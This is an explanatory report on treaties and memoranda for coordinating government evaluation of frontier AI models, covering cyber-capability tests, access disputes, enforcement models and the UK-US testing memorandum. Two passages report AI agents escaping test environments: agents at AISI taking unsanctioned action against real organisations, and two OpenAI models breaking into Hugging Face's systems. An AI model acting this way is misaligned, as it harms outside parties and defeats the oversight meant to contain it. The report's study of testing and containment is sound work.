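# Bilateral agreements and treaties for coordinating frontier AI evaluation

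## What governments try to coordinate when they test frontier AI

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, a growing number of governments have set up bodies to evaluate these models through structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do and what a determined user can make it do. Most frontier models come from a handful of companies in the United States and China, so governments elsewhere need access to foreign models to test them. They also benefit from methods that match those of other governments, since few evaluation bodies have the resources to repeat everyone else's work, and they need reasons to trust results they did not produce.

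Agreements between governments are one way to secure these things. They range from short statements of intent between two institutes to proposals for a worldwide convention, and they differ in how fast they start to work, how long they last and whether they can be enforced.

### A test from start to result

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing and research body, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It has studied more than 30 frontier systems for abilities in areas including cyberattack, chemistry and biology, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In April 2026, AISI tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could break into a company's computer network and take it over without human help. Anthropic, the model's US developer, had just announced the model and considered it too dangerous to release, according to an opinion article from CEPA, a Washington think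 tank.

Simple tests could not settle that. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the player must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level ones, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each exercise tests a skill in isolation, and a real intrusion combines dozens of them in sequence. So AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the same simulation, explains that the steps are grouped into nine milestones for scoring and that the goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database.

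In each of ten attempts, the testers gave the model initial access to the network, told it to attack, and let it use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three attempts, the first model to do so, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended business networks once someone had given it access. The simulation had no human defenders or defensive software, and a model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say how Mythos Preview would perform against a well-defended target.

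The score also depends on how hard the testers try. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit, and AISI expected a larger token budget to produce a better score. Evaluators use the term capability elicitation for drawing out a model's best performance, and a test that does too little of it will understate the danger. Failures can also mislead. In April the model did not finish AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure was poor evidence about industrial systems. A month later, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, a newer version of the same model solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. A government relying on the April figures would therefore have been out of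 date by mid-May.

These tests carry their own risks. To see the worst a model can do, AISI runs it with some safety filters off and with access to the open internet. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) discloses that agents under test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. Other governments therefore have reason to ask how well a partner contains its experiments before they agree to share a model with it.

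### Why a model built abroad is everyone's concern

The UK illustrates the problem because it has a strong testing institute but little control over what the institute tests. Most of the leading models come from firms in the United States and China, outside the reach of British law, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) observes. The models' effects still cross borders, because anyone with an internet connection and an account can use many of them, and an attacker with a model's help can pick targets in any country. AI agents, which are models that act on computers by themselves, have also crossed organisational boundaries without being instructed to. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*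 (Stan, 2026) calls this the first documented case of its kind.

Testing matters more for open-weight models, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can run the model on private hardware, beyond the developer's control. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and announced that the weights would follow by 27 July. Before that date AISI and CAISI, the US government's testing centre in the Commerce Department, examined the model together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and Moonshot later published the weights.

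Kimi K3 was clearly weaker than the best American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it achieved no full exploit on a separate set of 41 hacking tasks, while the leading US models achieved 20. Still, an openly available model had finished the same simulation that no model had finished before April. AISI measured the general lag in cyber ability for leading open-weight models at four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten in 2025, but cautioned that the figure does not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps. If the lag roughly holds, a government that learns in spring what a closed American model can do has until about autumn before a similar model is free to download.

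Foreign testing can also benefit the country where a model is developed. According to CEPA, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025. Users in the United States got the safer version along with everyone else.

### Methods, access, results and decisions

Governments that say they want to "cooperate on AI testing" may mean any of four things, which are worth distinguishing because governments give up much more by sharing some than others.

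Test methods are the easiest to coordinate, because sharing them gives away few secrets. They cover which abilities to test, how to build the task, how large a budget to allow and how to score the outcome. Agreement on them matters because two institutes can test the same model without error and still report different abilities, as they would on The Last Ones if one allowed 10 million tokens and the other 100 million. AISI publishes its evaluation software, Inspect, for anyone to use. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that several other national institutes, including the American one, already run it.

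Access to models is harder to coordinate, since the developer holds the model and its home government may want a say in who tests it. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked American labs to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The stated aim was to ensure that US systems were secure before partners saw the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) includes a blunter justification: "Because they're American companies". Access resumed after 17 days. Because the request went to the companies, a promise between the two institutes could not by itself have prevented the interruption.

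Sharing results carries a different risk, because a detailed finding about how a model helps with a weapon, or how to get around its safeguards, is itself dangerous information. The finding may also embarrass a leading national company. An institute can publish it, share it with partners in confidence or keep it within the country. A partner that receives only a summary must decide whether to trust it, which is easier if the partner knows and accepts the test method.

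Of the things governments try to coordinate, release decisions are the furthest removed from testing itself. If a model succeeds in three of ten runs on a simulated network, governments need a threshold to judge whether three is too many. The MPs' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put the absence of agreed thresholds first among ten gaps in British arrangements. Two governments could share methods, access and results completely and still disagree about whether a model should go on sale. In the Kimi K3 exercise, Britain and the United States ran one test and published one assessment, but the decision on the weights remained with a company in Beijing.

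### Who tests, and with what powers

AISI is the best-known tester, but it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so its access depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not settle access before release, disclosure of incidents, or what happens when the institute and the company reach different conclusions about safety.

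The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although the older initials remain more familiar. It too has relied on voluntary agreements with developers. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and has no permanent leader and no recent public reports. Its officials now answer informally to a White House office. This matters to any partner because the US government has influence over developers that the centre lacks. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July 2026 the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

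The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the clear exception to the rule that governments test models only with the developer's consent. The EU's AI Act gave it enforcement powers over general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. It can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to do so (Article 92), and tell a provider to restrict or withdraw a model (Article 93). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The unit that uses these powers has 36 people, Stan found. AISI has none of these powers but has over 100 technical staff. Because one body has the legal authority and the other has more testing skill, there is a practical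 argument for some form of cooperation between them.

Japan, Singapore and Canada founded their institutes as research and testing bodies without powers of compulsion. (Canada's is also abbreviated CAISI.) Together with the UK, the US, the EU, South Korea, France, Kenya and Australia, they started what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, usually called the Network. According to CEPA, Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up their own institutes.

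### From memorandum to treaty

The loosest instrument in common use is the memorandum of understanding, a written statement of intended cooperation that normally has no legal force. Britain and the United States signed one on AI testing in 2024. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), calls such bilateral deals "the responsive layer of AI safety governance". In a network, a group of governments cooperates voluntarily in the same way, with regular meetings and joint exercises.

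An adequacy decision works differently because only one side makes it. A government or regulator examines another country's rules and decides, under its own law, that they provide good enough protection. The decision has legal effect at home but commits the other country to nothing, and whoever made it can withdraw it.

Under a mutual recognition agreement, each side accepts the other's tests or inspections in place of its own. These agreements often depend on a finding of equivalence, meaning that the other side's system gives the same assurance by its own methods. For example, Japan would treat a UK test of an AI model as if Japan had run it. A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. A multilateral treaty usually enters into force, meaning it becomes binding, only after a set number of states have ratified it.

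The order from memorandum to treaty is only rough. A government chooses separately how many partners to have and whether to be legally bound, and both bilateral and multilateral agreements exist in binding and non-binding forms, although the order encourages people to think of bilateral ones as non-binding and multilateral ones as binding. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title and whether it has two parties or more. Some mutual recognition agreements meet that definition and are binding bilateral treaties, while others are arrangements between agencies with no treaty force.

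| | Not legally binding | Legally binding |
|---|---|---|
| Two parties | UK–US memorandum on AI testing (2024) | EU–US mutual recognition agreement for several product sectors (1998) |
| Many parties | The Network | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) |

Adequacy decisions do not fit in the table, since nobody agrees to anything.

### Speed, durability and enforcement

Three measures help to compare these forms. The first is speed, the time from the opening of talks, or from signature, to the arrangement working in practice. Measuring it takes two dates, and the second should mark a real use, such as a joint test or an accepted report, rather than a signing ceremony. The UK and US institutes signed in April 2024 and published a joint evaluation of an Anthropic model that November, according to AISI's dated record of its work. Seven months is quick for diplomacy, but it is no shorter than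 the four to seven months by which open-weight models lag the frontier.

Durability is how well an arrangement survives changes of government, court rulings and disputes. The best evidence of it is what happened when one side had a reason to leave or stop cooperating, since years of calm are little guide. By that standard the British–American relationship has a mixed record. It outlasted a change of president, with the memorandum dating from Joe Biden's time and the joint Kimi K3 test taking place under Donald Trump. It faltered in September 2026 but recovered within three weeks, when the administration reversed its request, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported.

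Enforcement covers whatever detects a broken promise and penalizes the party that broke it. The best evidence of it is a documented breach that led to a fine, a lost privilege or public embarrassment that changed behaviour. A clean record is ambiguous, because a promise that everyone keeps looks the same from outside as one that nobody checks. It also matters whom a rule binds. The EU's fines apply to companies, so they give the EU no hold over a foreign government that tells a company to keep its model at home. The September episode does not count as a success for enforcement either, because the Straits Times report does not link the American reversal to any consequence that Britain imposed.

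## Deciding which parts of testing need a binding agreement

Governments often choose between bilateral and multilateral treaties out of habit. Blum (2008), in *Bilateralism, Multilateralism, and the Architecture of International Law*, observes that a preference for one or the other often follows political allegiance or departmental affiliation, with little thought about how each form works.

For each of the four things that governments try to coordinate (methods, access, results and release decisions), the designer of an agreement should ask whether a party would gain by breaking its promise. If not, a memorandum or a shared technical standard will do, and a treaty adds years of negotiation for little benefit. If so, the agreement needs a way to detect and penalize breaches.

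### Test methods

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps answer that question. Suppose Britain and Japan can each test a model's hacking ability by method A, with a large token budget, or method B, with a small one. Their results are comparable only if they use the same method. In each cell below, the first number is Britain's payoff and the second is Japan's. The sizes of the payoffs are illustrative.

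| | Japan uses A | Japan uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Britain uses A** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Britain uses B** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Once both countries use the same method, one that switches alone lowers its payoff from 3 to 1. This is a coordination game, and the agreement is self-enforcing. Guzman and Meyer (2010) argue in *International Soft Law* that in such simple cases any way of settling on a common choice will produce compliance. Soft law, meaning commitments that are not legally binding, may then be better because it takes less bureaucratic effort.

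In practice, each country will usually prefer one of the methods. If Britain has already trained its staff on A and Japan on B, matching on A might be worth 4 to Britain and 2 to Japan, and matching on B the reverse. Both still prefer a match, but they will argue over whose method to use. Game theorists call this the Battle of the Sexes, and Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, think it describes most negotiations over international standards. Lawyers tend to overlook it. Shaffer and Pollack cite a database search that found more than 3,000 legal articles mentioning the prisoner's dilemma and 75 mentioning the Battle of the Sexes. The difficulty comes before signing, when the stronger party usually gets its way, sometimes by moving first and leaving the others to adapt. Britain did something like this, more gently, by giving away its Inspect software.

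Agreements on test methods are self-enforcing only while little depends on the scores. Once a result decides whether a company may sell its model, the company's government has a reason to apply the agreed method weakly, with a poor prompt or few attempts. A commitment on methods then has the same problems as a commitment on releases.

### Access and results

A party that did not promise access can often block it, as the White House's intervention in September 2026 showed. An agreement on access therefore needs a commitment from an office of the home government that has authority over the companies.

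Retaliation is also unequal, because a country without frontier developers has no models to withhold in return. It can offer skilled testing, which improves the developer's product and gives the developer's home country a reason to keep cooperating even without a penalty for stopping. That reason is weakest when the home government fears for its own security, which is also when it is least willing to be bound.

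A government gains little by publishing a partner's secret findings, so leaks are more likely to come from theft, carelessness or quiet disclosure to a domestic competitor of the company tested. Ending cooperation after a leak does not recover the secret, so governments need rules beforehand on who may read a report, where they keep it and whom they may tell. Making these rules binding helps because each country can then penalize violations under its own secrecy laws. Two governments can sign a narrow binding agreement on confidential information and leave the rest of their cooperation in a memorandum.

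### Release decisions

Suppose the United States and China promise each other that their companies will not release a frontier model until it passes agreed tests. Waiting reduces revenue and may mean losing a technical lead, so each country does best if its companies release while the other's wait.

| | China holds back | China releases |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US releases** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

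Whatever China does, the United States scores more by releasing. It gets 5 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China also releases. China faces the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both release and get 1, although both would get 3 if they held back.

Researchers disagree about whether the prisoner's dilemma is the right model. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of AI safety scenarios built on classic games, uses it for capability races but uses the stag hunt for the adoption of safe practices. In a stag hunt, each party prefers to cooperate as long as it trusts the other to do the same. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence, at a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. The outcome depended mainly on how bad each state thought a loss of control would be, compared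 with the benefit of winning. If both thought the loss fairly small, racing was the only stable outcome, and the prisoner's dilemma is one such case. If both rated it higher, each wanted a mutual pause but feared being the only one to stop. If both rated it very high, each would pause whatever the other did. In another case, the leader would pause and the laggard would race.

A delay of a few weeks before release is a smaller matter than a moratorium on superintelligence, but the same disagreement applies. If governments are in a stag hunt, the agreement mostly has to reassure each that the other will cooperate, and regular exchanges of information may be enough. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, it has to make cheating leave a government worse off. A government cannot observe its rival's payoffs, so it is prudent to design for the prisoner's dilemma, which is the harder case.

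### How much inspection a promise needs

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, both sides cheat. Release decisions recur, however, so a party that cheats in one round can lose cooperation in later ones. T is the payoff for cheating while the other side cooperates (5), R is the payoff when both cooperate (3), and P is the payoff when both cheat (1). The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is the weight a government puts on the next round compared with this one. It is lower if the government is impatient or expects the relationship to end. In this model, inspectors detect cheating with probability q in each round, and detection ends cooperation for good.

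A breach brings an extra T − R = 2 now. If inspectors detect it, the cheat loses R − P = 2 in every later round. Those rounds carry weights d, d², d³ and so on, which add up to d/(1 − d), so the total loss is worth d(R − P)/(1 − d) today. The cheat suffers it only with probability q. Cooperation therefore holds when

q × d(R − P)/(1 − d) ≥ T − R,

which rearranges to

q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / (d(R − P)).

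At d = 0.9, lost cooperation is worth 18, so inspectors need to catch a breach with probability 2/18, or about 0.11. At d = 0.6, it is worth 3, and the required probability rises to 0.67. At d = 0.5, detection must be certain, and below that no amount of inspection is enough to deter cheating. The threshold is the same for a party that plans to cheat in every round until it is caught, because it faces the same odds and payoffs each round.

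Inspections can therefore be far from perfect and still deter patient governments. Their frequency also matters. Suppose d is 0.9 per quarter but inspectors come once a year. The yearly discount factor is then about 0.66, and a government that cheats gains for a whole year before running any risk, so the annual inspection needs a 52% chance of finding the breach. Quarterly inspections deter just as well with an 11% chance each, which adds up to only 38% over the year.

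The formula also suggests that inspectors should focus on violations that are hard to detect. Everyone can see a public release, so a government that skips the tests altogether will almost certainly be found out. It is much harder to tell whether the tests were thorough, or whether a company used the model internally for months before submitting it. Inspectors therefore need test logs and records of internal use more than announcements. Even then, inspection makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two governments that each expect the other to cheat will both go on cheating.

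### What the formula leaves out

If inspectors wrongly report a breach in 5% of rounds and each report ends the agreement, cooperation at d = 0.9 is worth about 24 to each side instead of 30. The required detection probability also rises, from 0.11 to 0.21, because a party that may lose the agreement anyway has less reason to protect it. A temporary suspension with a chance to contest the finding does less damage than a permanent break but also deters less.

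The formula also assumes that a cheat loses its advantage once caught, but a developer that released early may keep its customers and its technical lead. If the cheat still scores 2.5 per round after discovery, the required probability of detection at d = 0.9 is 0.44. If it scores 2.8, even certain detection would not deter it. For this reason, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements by how much the first defector would improve its chance of winning the race.

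An agreement to pause frontier development may become harder to enforce as it ages. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyses a mutual pause with payoffs of 2.5 for pausing together, 3.2 for a secret advance that succeeds and 1.0 for an open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches about 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5, though a secret advance would still succeed about two times in three. Detection helps only if it comes while the other side can still respond, and that window shrinks because computing power keeps growing during the pause. In Gan's example, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader at the outset, 8.6 months after a year of pausing and 5.7 months after two. Monitoring therefore has to intensify, and after about month 19 it costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of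 monitoring extends this to about month 32, while doubling it makes the agreement not worthwhile from the start. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts, but the mechanism is plausible and is a reason for review dates that tighten inspection as the agreement ages.

Finally, the formula covers only two parties. With ten, ending cooperation punishes the nine that kept their word. Penalizing only the cheat burdens whoever does it, and Guzman and Meyer note that each injured state would prefer to leave that to another. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) also point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities may fall over time. More states and companies, including some outside the agreement, could then do what it prohibits and would need monitoring.

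### Hard law or soft law

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal published the standard account of this choice in 2000, and Shaffer and Pollack set it out in detail. Law is hard to the extent that it creates binding obligations, states them precisely and delegates their interpretation and enforcement to a third party, such as a court. It is soft if any of these features is weak, so a binding treaty made up of vague promises is also soft. States tend to choose hard law when cooperation would bring large gains and cheating would be tempting and harmful. Hard law makes a promise more credible because breaking it damages a state's reputation and may bring legal sanctions. However, it is slow and hard to negotiate, takes away some sovereignty and is difficult to change. Soft law is quicker to agree and easier to revise as states learn. Abbott and Snidal consider it a step towards hard law in some cases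 but often the better choice in its own right.

Testing methods change with every generation of models, and the parties have little reason to cheat on them, so they suit soft law. The parties have a strong reason to cheat on promises about releasing models, which points to hard law. A treaty could require testing and let a technical body set and revise the tests.

Shaffer and Pollack object that this account assumes too much harmony. When powerful states disagree about who should benefit, they may use soft law to undermine hard law, or the reverse, as the United States and the EU did over genetically modified food. Shaffer and Pollack also draw on the political scientist James Fearon, who divides cooperation into a bargaining stage and an enforcement stage. A long future makes enforcement easier. As d rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the required detection probability falls from 0.67 to 0.11. But a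 long future also gives states more reason to hold out for better terms, since they will live with them for longer, and this can make an agreement very hard to reach even if it would be easy to enforce.

Guzman and Meyer see a different cost in binding promises. When a state breaks one, retaliation and lost reputation hurt it without compensating its partner. Hard law deters more breaches but makes each remaining breach more damaging, so states should choose soft law when the added damage outweighs the benefit of deterrence. They also note that the United States and the Soviet Union observed the rules of the 1979 SALT II arms treaty for several years, each on condition that the other did so, although the United States never ratified it. Scott and Stephan raise a further objection in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, citing evidence from private contracts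 that outside coercion can crowd out voluntary compliance and suggesting that the same may happen between states. The evidence concerns individuals, so for governments this is only a conjecture.

### Two parties or many

The number of parties is a separate choice. Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* (2014) explains it with two costs. Transaction costs, which come from negotiating, monitoring and maintaining agreements, multiply under bilateralism. Covering every pair among 100 countries would take 4,950 negotiations, and covering every pair among the Network's ten founding members would take 45. The member surplus is the waste in a uniform multilateral deal, which has to be generous enough to attract the most reluctant member and so gives the others more than they needed to join.

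A small example shows how the two trade off. Suppose a founding government wants three others to accept rules that cost them 1, 2 and 9. Under a single treaty on equal terms, the founder must offer each of them 9, or 27 in total. Three separate deals cost 12, so the member surplus under the single treaty is 15. Now suppose every agreement costs c to negotiate and run, regardless of its size. Separate deals then cost 12 + 3c and a single treaty costs 27 + c. The founder can also offer the first two countries a joint agreement at 2 each and deal with the third alone, for 13 + 2c. Separate deals are cheapest if c is below 1, the single treaty is cheapest if c is above 14, and the mixture is cheapest in between. The founder may also leave the third country out if its participation is not worth 9 + c.

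Thompson and Verdier therefore expect multilateral agreements where only transaction costs are high and bilateral ones where only the member surplus is high. Where both are high, they expect a mixture, with the most countries excluded. In their examples, foreign investment rests on more than 2,700 bilateral treaties and human rights mostly on multilateral ones, while climate and trade combine the two. When they wrote, only 38 countries had accepted binding emissions targets. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* likewise treats bilateral diplomacy as an efficient part of the multilateral nuclear regime.

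The four cases, which the authors rated themselves, illustrate the theory but do little to test it, and the authors concede that their prediction of high exclusion was only partly right for trade. They also consider rival explanations, including that powerful states prefer bilateral deals because they can divide weaker partners. They answer that powerful states often choose to negotiate with a group, but accept that the threat of separate deals can tilt the group's terms.

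Two of the model's assumptions fit AI testing badly. It assumes that no one cheats after signing, so it does not help with promises about release. It also assumes a founder that pays reluctant members to join, but the obvious founder in AI testing is the United States, which also gives up the most by sharing access to its models. The model's comparison of costs is still useful. Common test methods cost most countries about the same, which favours one arrangement for all. Access costs a country with frontier developers a great deal and other countries almost nothing, which favours separate deals. But if a government cannot verify its partners' costs, they may all exaggerate them, and Thompson and Verdier conclude that bilateral tailoring then loses its advantage over uniform terms.

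### A worked sorting: the EU and Britain

Broad categories such as "methods" and "results" still contain tasks that call for different treatment. *Looking Ahead*, an Oxford policy brief by Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), sorts the common work of the EU AI Office and AISI into four levels of engagement: collaboration (joint work), coordination (aligned work), communication (shared work) and separation (separate work). Some of its entries are below.

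| Task | Joint | Aligned | Shared | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running tests | Test models together after release | Agree who tests which systems | Exchange testing tools | Tests that need sensitive information or model access |
| Interpreting results | Recognize each other's results | Meet regularly to compare readings | Exchange interpretations | Repeat the analysis where methods are uncertain |
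| Risk thresholds | Research how to set them | Align the way of measuring them | Exchange methods and research | Set levels to suit domestic priorities |
| Incident reports | Build a common registry | Agree what counts as an incident | Pass on domestic reports | Monitor highly sensitive incidents |

Joint work suits urgent problems that neither body can solve alone and that involve little secrecy. Aligned work suits tasks where results must be compatible and each side has its own strengths. For example, AISI might develop new tests while the AI Office builds them into regulation. Sharing information is enough when both sides would benefit from knowing more. Work should stay separate when it is sensitive, when the drawbacks of cooperation would outweigh the benefits, or when the two governments want different things, as they may when setting risk thresholds, which is partly a political decision.

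The sorting is based on secrecy, effort and priorities, and some of it would change if it also took into account who would gain by cheating. The brief lists mutual recognition of results as joint work, but recognition gives each government a reason to go easy on its own companies, so it needs firmer guarantees than a shared research project. Close partners can also sometimes run sensitive tests together, although the table keeps these separate. The brief itself cites Britain's joint pre-release tests with the United States, Japan and Singapore as precedents.

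When the brief appeared in March 2025, the AI Office had not run any technical evaluations and could not yet fine developers. Now that it can fine them, a company that voluntarily gives AISI a model will want to know whether the findings could reach the Office, and any agreement between the two institutions would have to settle this early. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest a specific memorandum of understanding between them as a first step toward aligning their evaluations.

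## Signing and running a bilateral testing agreement

Britain and the United States already have the kind of memorandum that Thurnherr and colleagues proposed for Britain and the EU. The two countries' institutes have tested models together under it since 2024, and the arrangement went through an open dispute over access in 2026.

### What the two governments wrote down

Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, and the British technology secretary signed the memorandum on 1 April 2024, according to the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). The next day the British government published a summary of the memorandum's main elements, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024).

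The scope is wide and vague. The institutes intend to build an "interoperable programme of work", so that each can use the other's tests and compare results. They also intend to develop a shared approach to evaluation methods, infrastructure and processes. The summary does not specify which models they will test, which risks they will look for or how often they will test. Each institute decides these for itself. AISI, for example, said in October 2024 that it had concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art.

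Only the clause on joint testing includes a number. The institutes intend to carry out at least one joint exercise "on a publicly accessible model". This is modest, since both institutes can already access such a model. When AISI announced the deal, it also listed shared access to models among the things agreed, but the published summary has no such clause.

The institutes intend only to "explore" staff exchanges. That is a pity, because much of the skill in capability elicitation lies in adjusting prompts and tools by trial and error, and testers learn this faster by visiting colleagues than by reading reports.

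The institutes also intend to share information across all their activities, in accordance with national laws, regulations and contracts. That condition weakens the promise considerably, because a developer's contract with AISI can forbid passing a finding to the US institute, and a US law or regulation can stop a transfer. The summary has no rules on who may read a partner's report, where it is kept or what happens after a leak.

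The memorandum is not legally binding, and it uses the verb "intend" throughout to make that clear. The summary mentions no duration, notice period or way to settle disputes, so either government could stop cooperating at any time without giving a reason. This easy exit helped the two sides sign within five months of announcing their institutes. A drafter who wants to keep that speed can still add a few lines requiring some weeks' notice before leaving, return or deletion of the partner's data, and continued confidentiality after the agreement ends.

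The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), dated 13 October, shows what governments now put into a bilateral testing agreement. It renews a partnership the two countries announced in May 2024.

| | UK–US memorandum, April 2024 | UK–Canada partnership, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Shared approach to evaluation | Regular exchanges on capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods |
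| Joint tests | At least one, on a publicly accessible model | "Exploring" coordinated evaluations |
| Staff | Explore exchanges | Explore exchanges |
| Information | All activities, subject to laws and contracts | Better sharing arrangements, with Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports |
| Standards | Work with other governments on international standards | Interoperable standards that help each side recognise good security practice |
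| Unreleased models | No clause in the summary | No clause in the announcement |
| Duration and exit | No clause in the summary | No clause in the announcement |

The most practical addition is the channel through Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Its members already have cleared staff and rules for handling each other's secrets, so the UK and Canada can share a dangerous finding without first creating a procedure. Japan, Germany and the EU AI Office are outside the partnership, so a UK agreement with any of them needs its own rules for handling secrets.

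The agreement between Britain and Canada does not include access to unreleased models because neither country has authority over the American companies that build most of them. AISI's May 2026 agreement with its Australian counterpart is similar, covering best practice in evaluation and the sharing of research findings.

### The second layer: agreements with developers

An institute gets models from companies through separate, voluntary arrangements. AISI has announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind (December 2025) and a collaboration with Microsoft on high-risk capabilities and safeguards (May 2026), alongside its longer-running work with Anthropic and OpenAI. Two institutes can therefore test an unreleased model together only if both want to and the developer agrees to give both of them access.

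In June 2024 AISI tested the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with the American institute, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic’s Claude 3.5 Sonnet AI model*. This was the memorandum's first practical use, less than three months after signature. A forum post about the release, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, complained that AISI's access seemed "maximally shallow", meaning that the testers probably could not turn off the model's safeguards. This was a reasonable guess based on Anthropic's silence on the point. The post added that users may later find abilities that a shallow test missed, because they have far more time than the testers.

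By autumn 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported working with the British and American institutes to strengthen their safeguards, and developers were giving the testers deep access to their systems, as Whittaker describes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. By July 2026, AISI could have a developer switch off the cyber classifiers that block help with hacking so that it could run its tests. No law required this access. The companies granted more of it as they came to trust the testers, which is the best argument for leaving such arrangements informal at the start. There is still discussion about how to give outsiders deep access securely. The Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, held three workshops on the question in late 2025, which led to Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access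 to Frontier AI* (2026), a paper written with Google's support.

### The joint tests of late 2024

The institutes' best-known work under the agreement is two joint pre-deployment tests, one of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and one of OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. The institutes gave each developer their findings before release and published them four weeks after release for Claude and 13 days after release for o1.

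"Joint" had a limited meaning. Each institute ran its own tests on the same model, and the two compared notes on methods and on how to read the results. According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, they covered biology, cyberattack, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers the first three. (US AISI was then the name of the American centre, now CAISI.)

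Most tests treated the model as an agent. The testers' software sent it a task with a list of tools, ran each command it proposed in a sealed virtual machine, returned the output, and repeated this until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. Staff first ran a small development set of tasks to find faults in their set-up, then adjusted the prompts and ran the full set. Some faults remained in the o1 tests, so staff went back to the development set and ran everything again.

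| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

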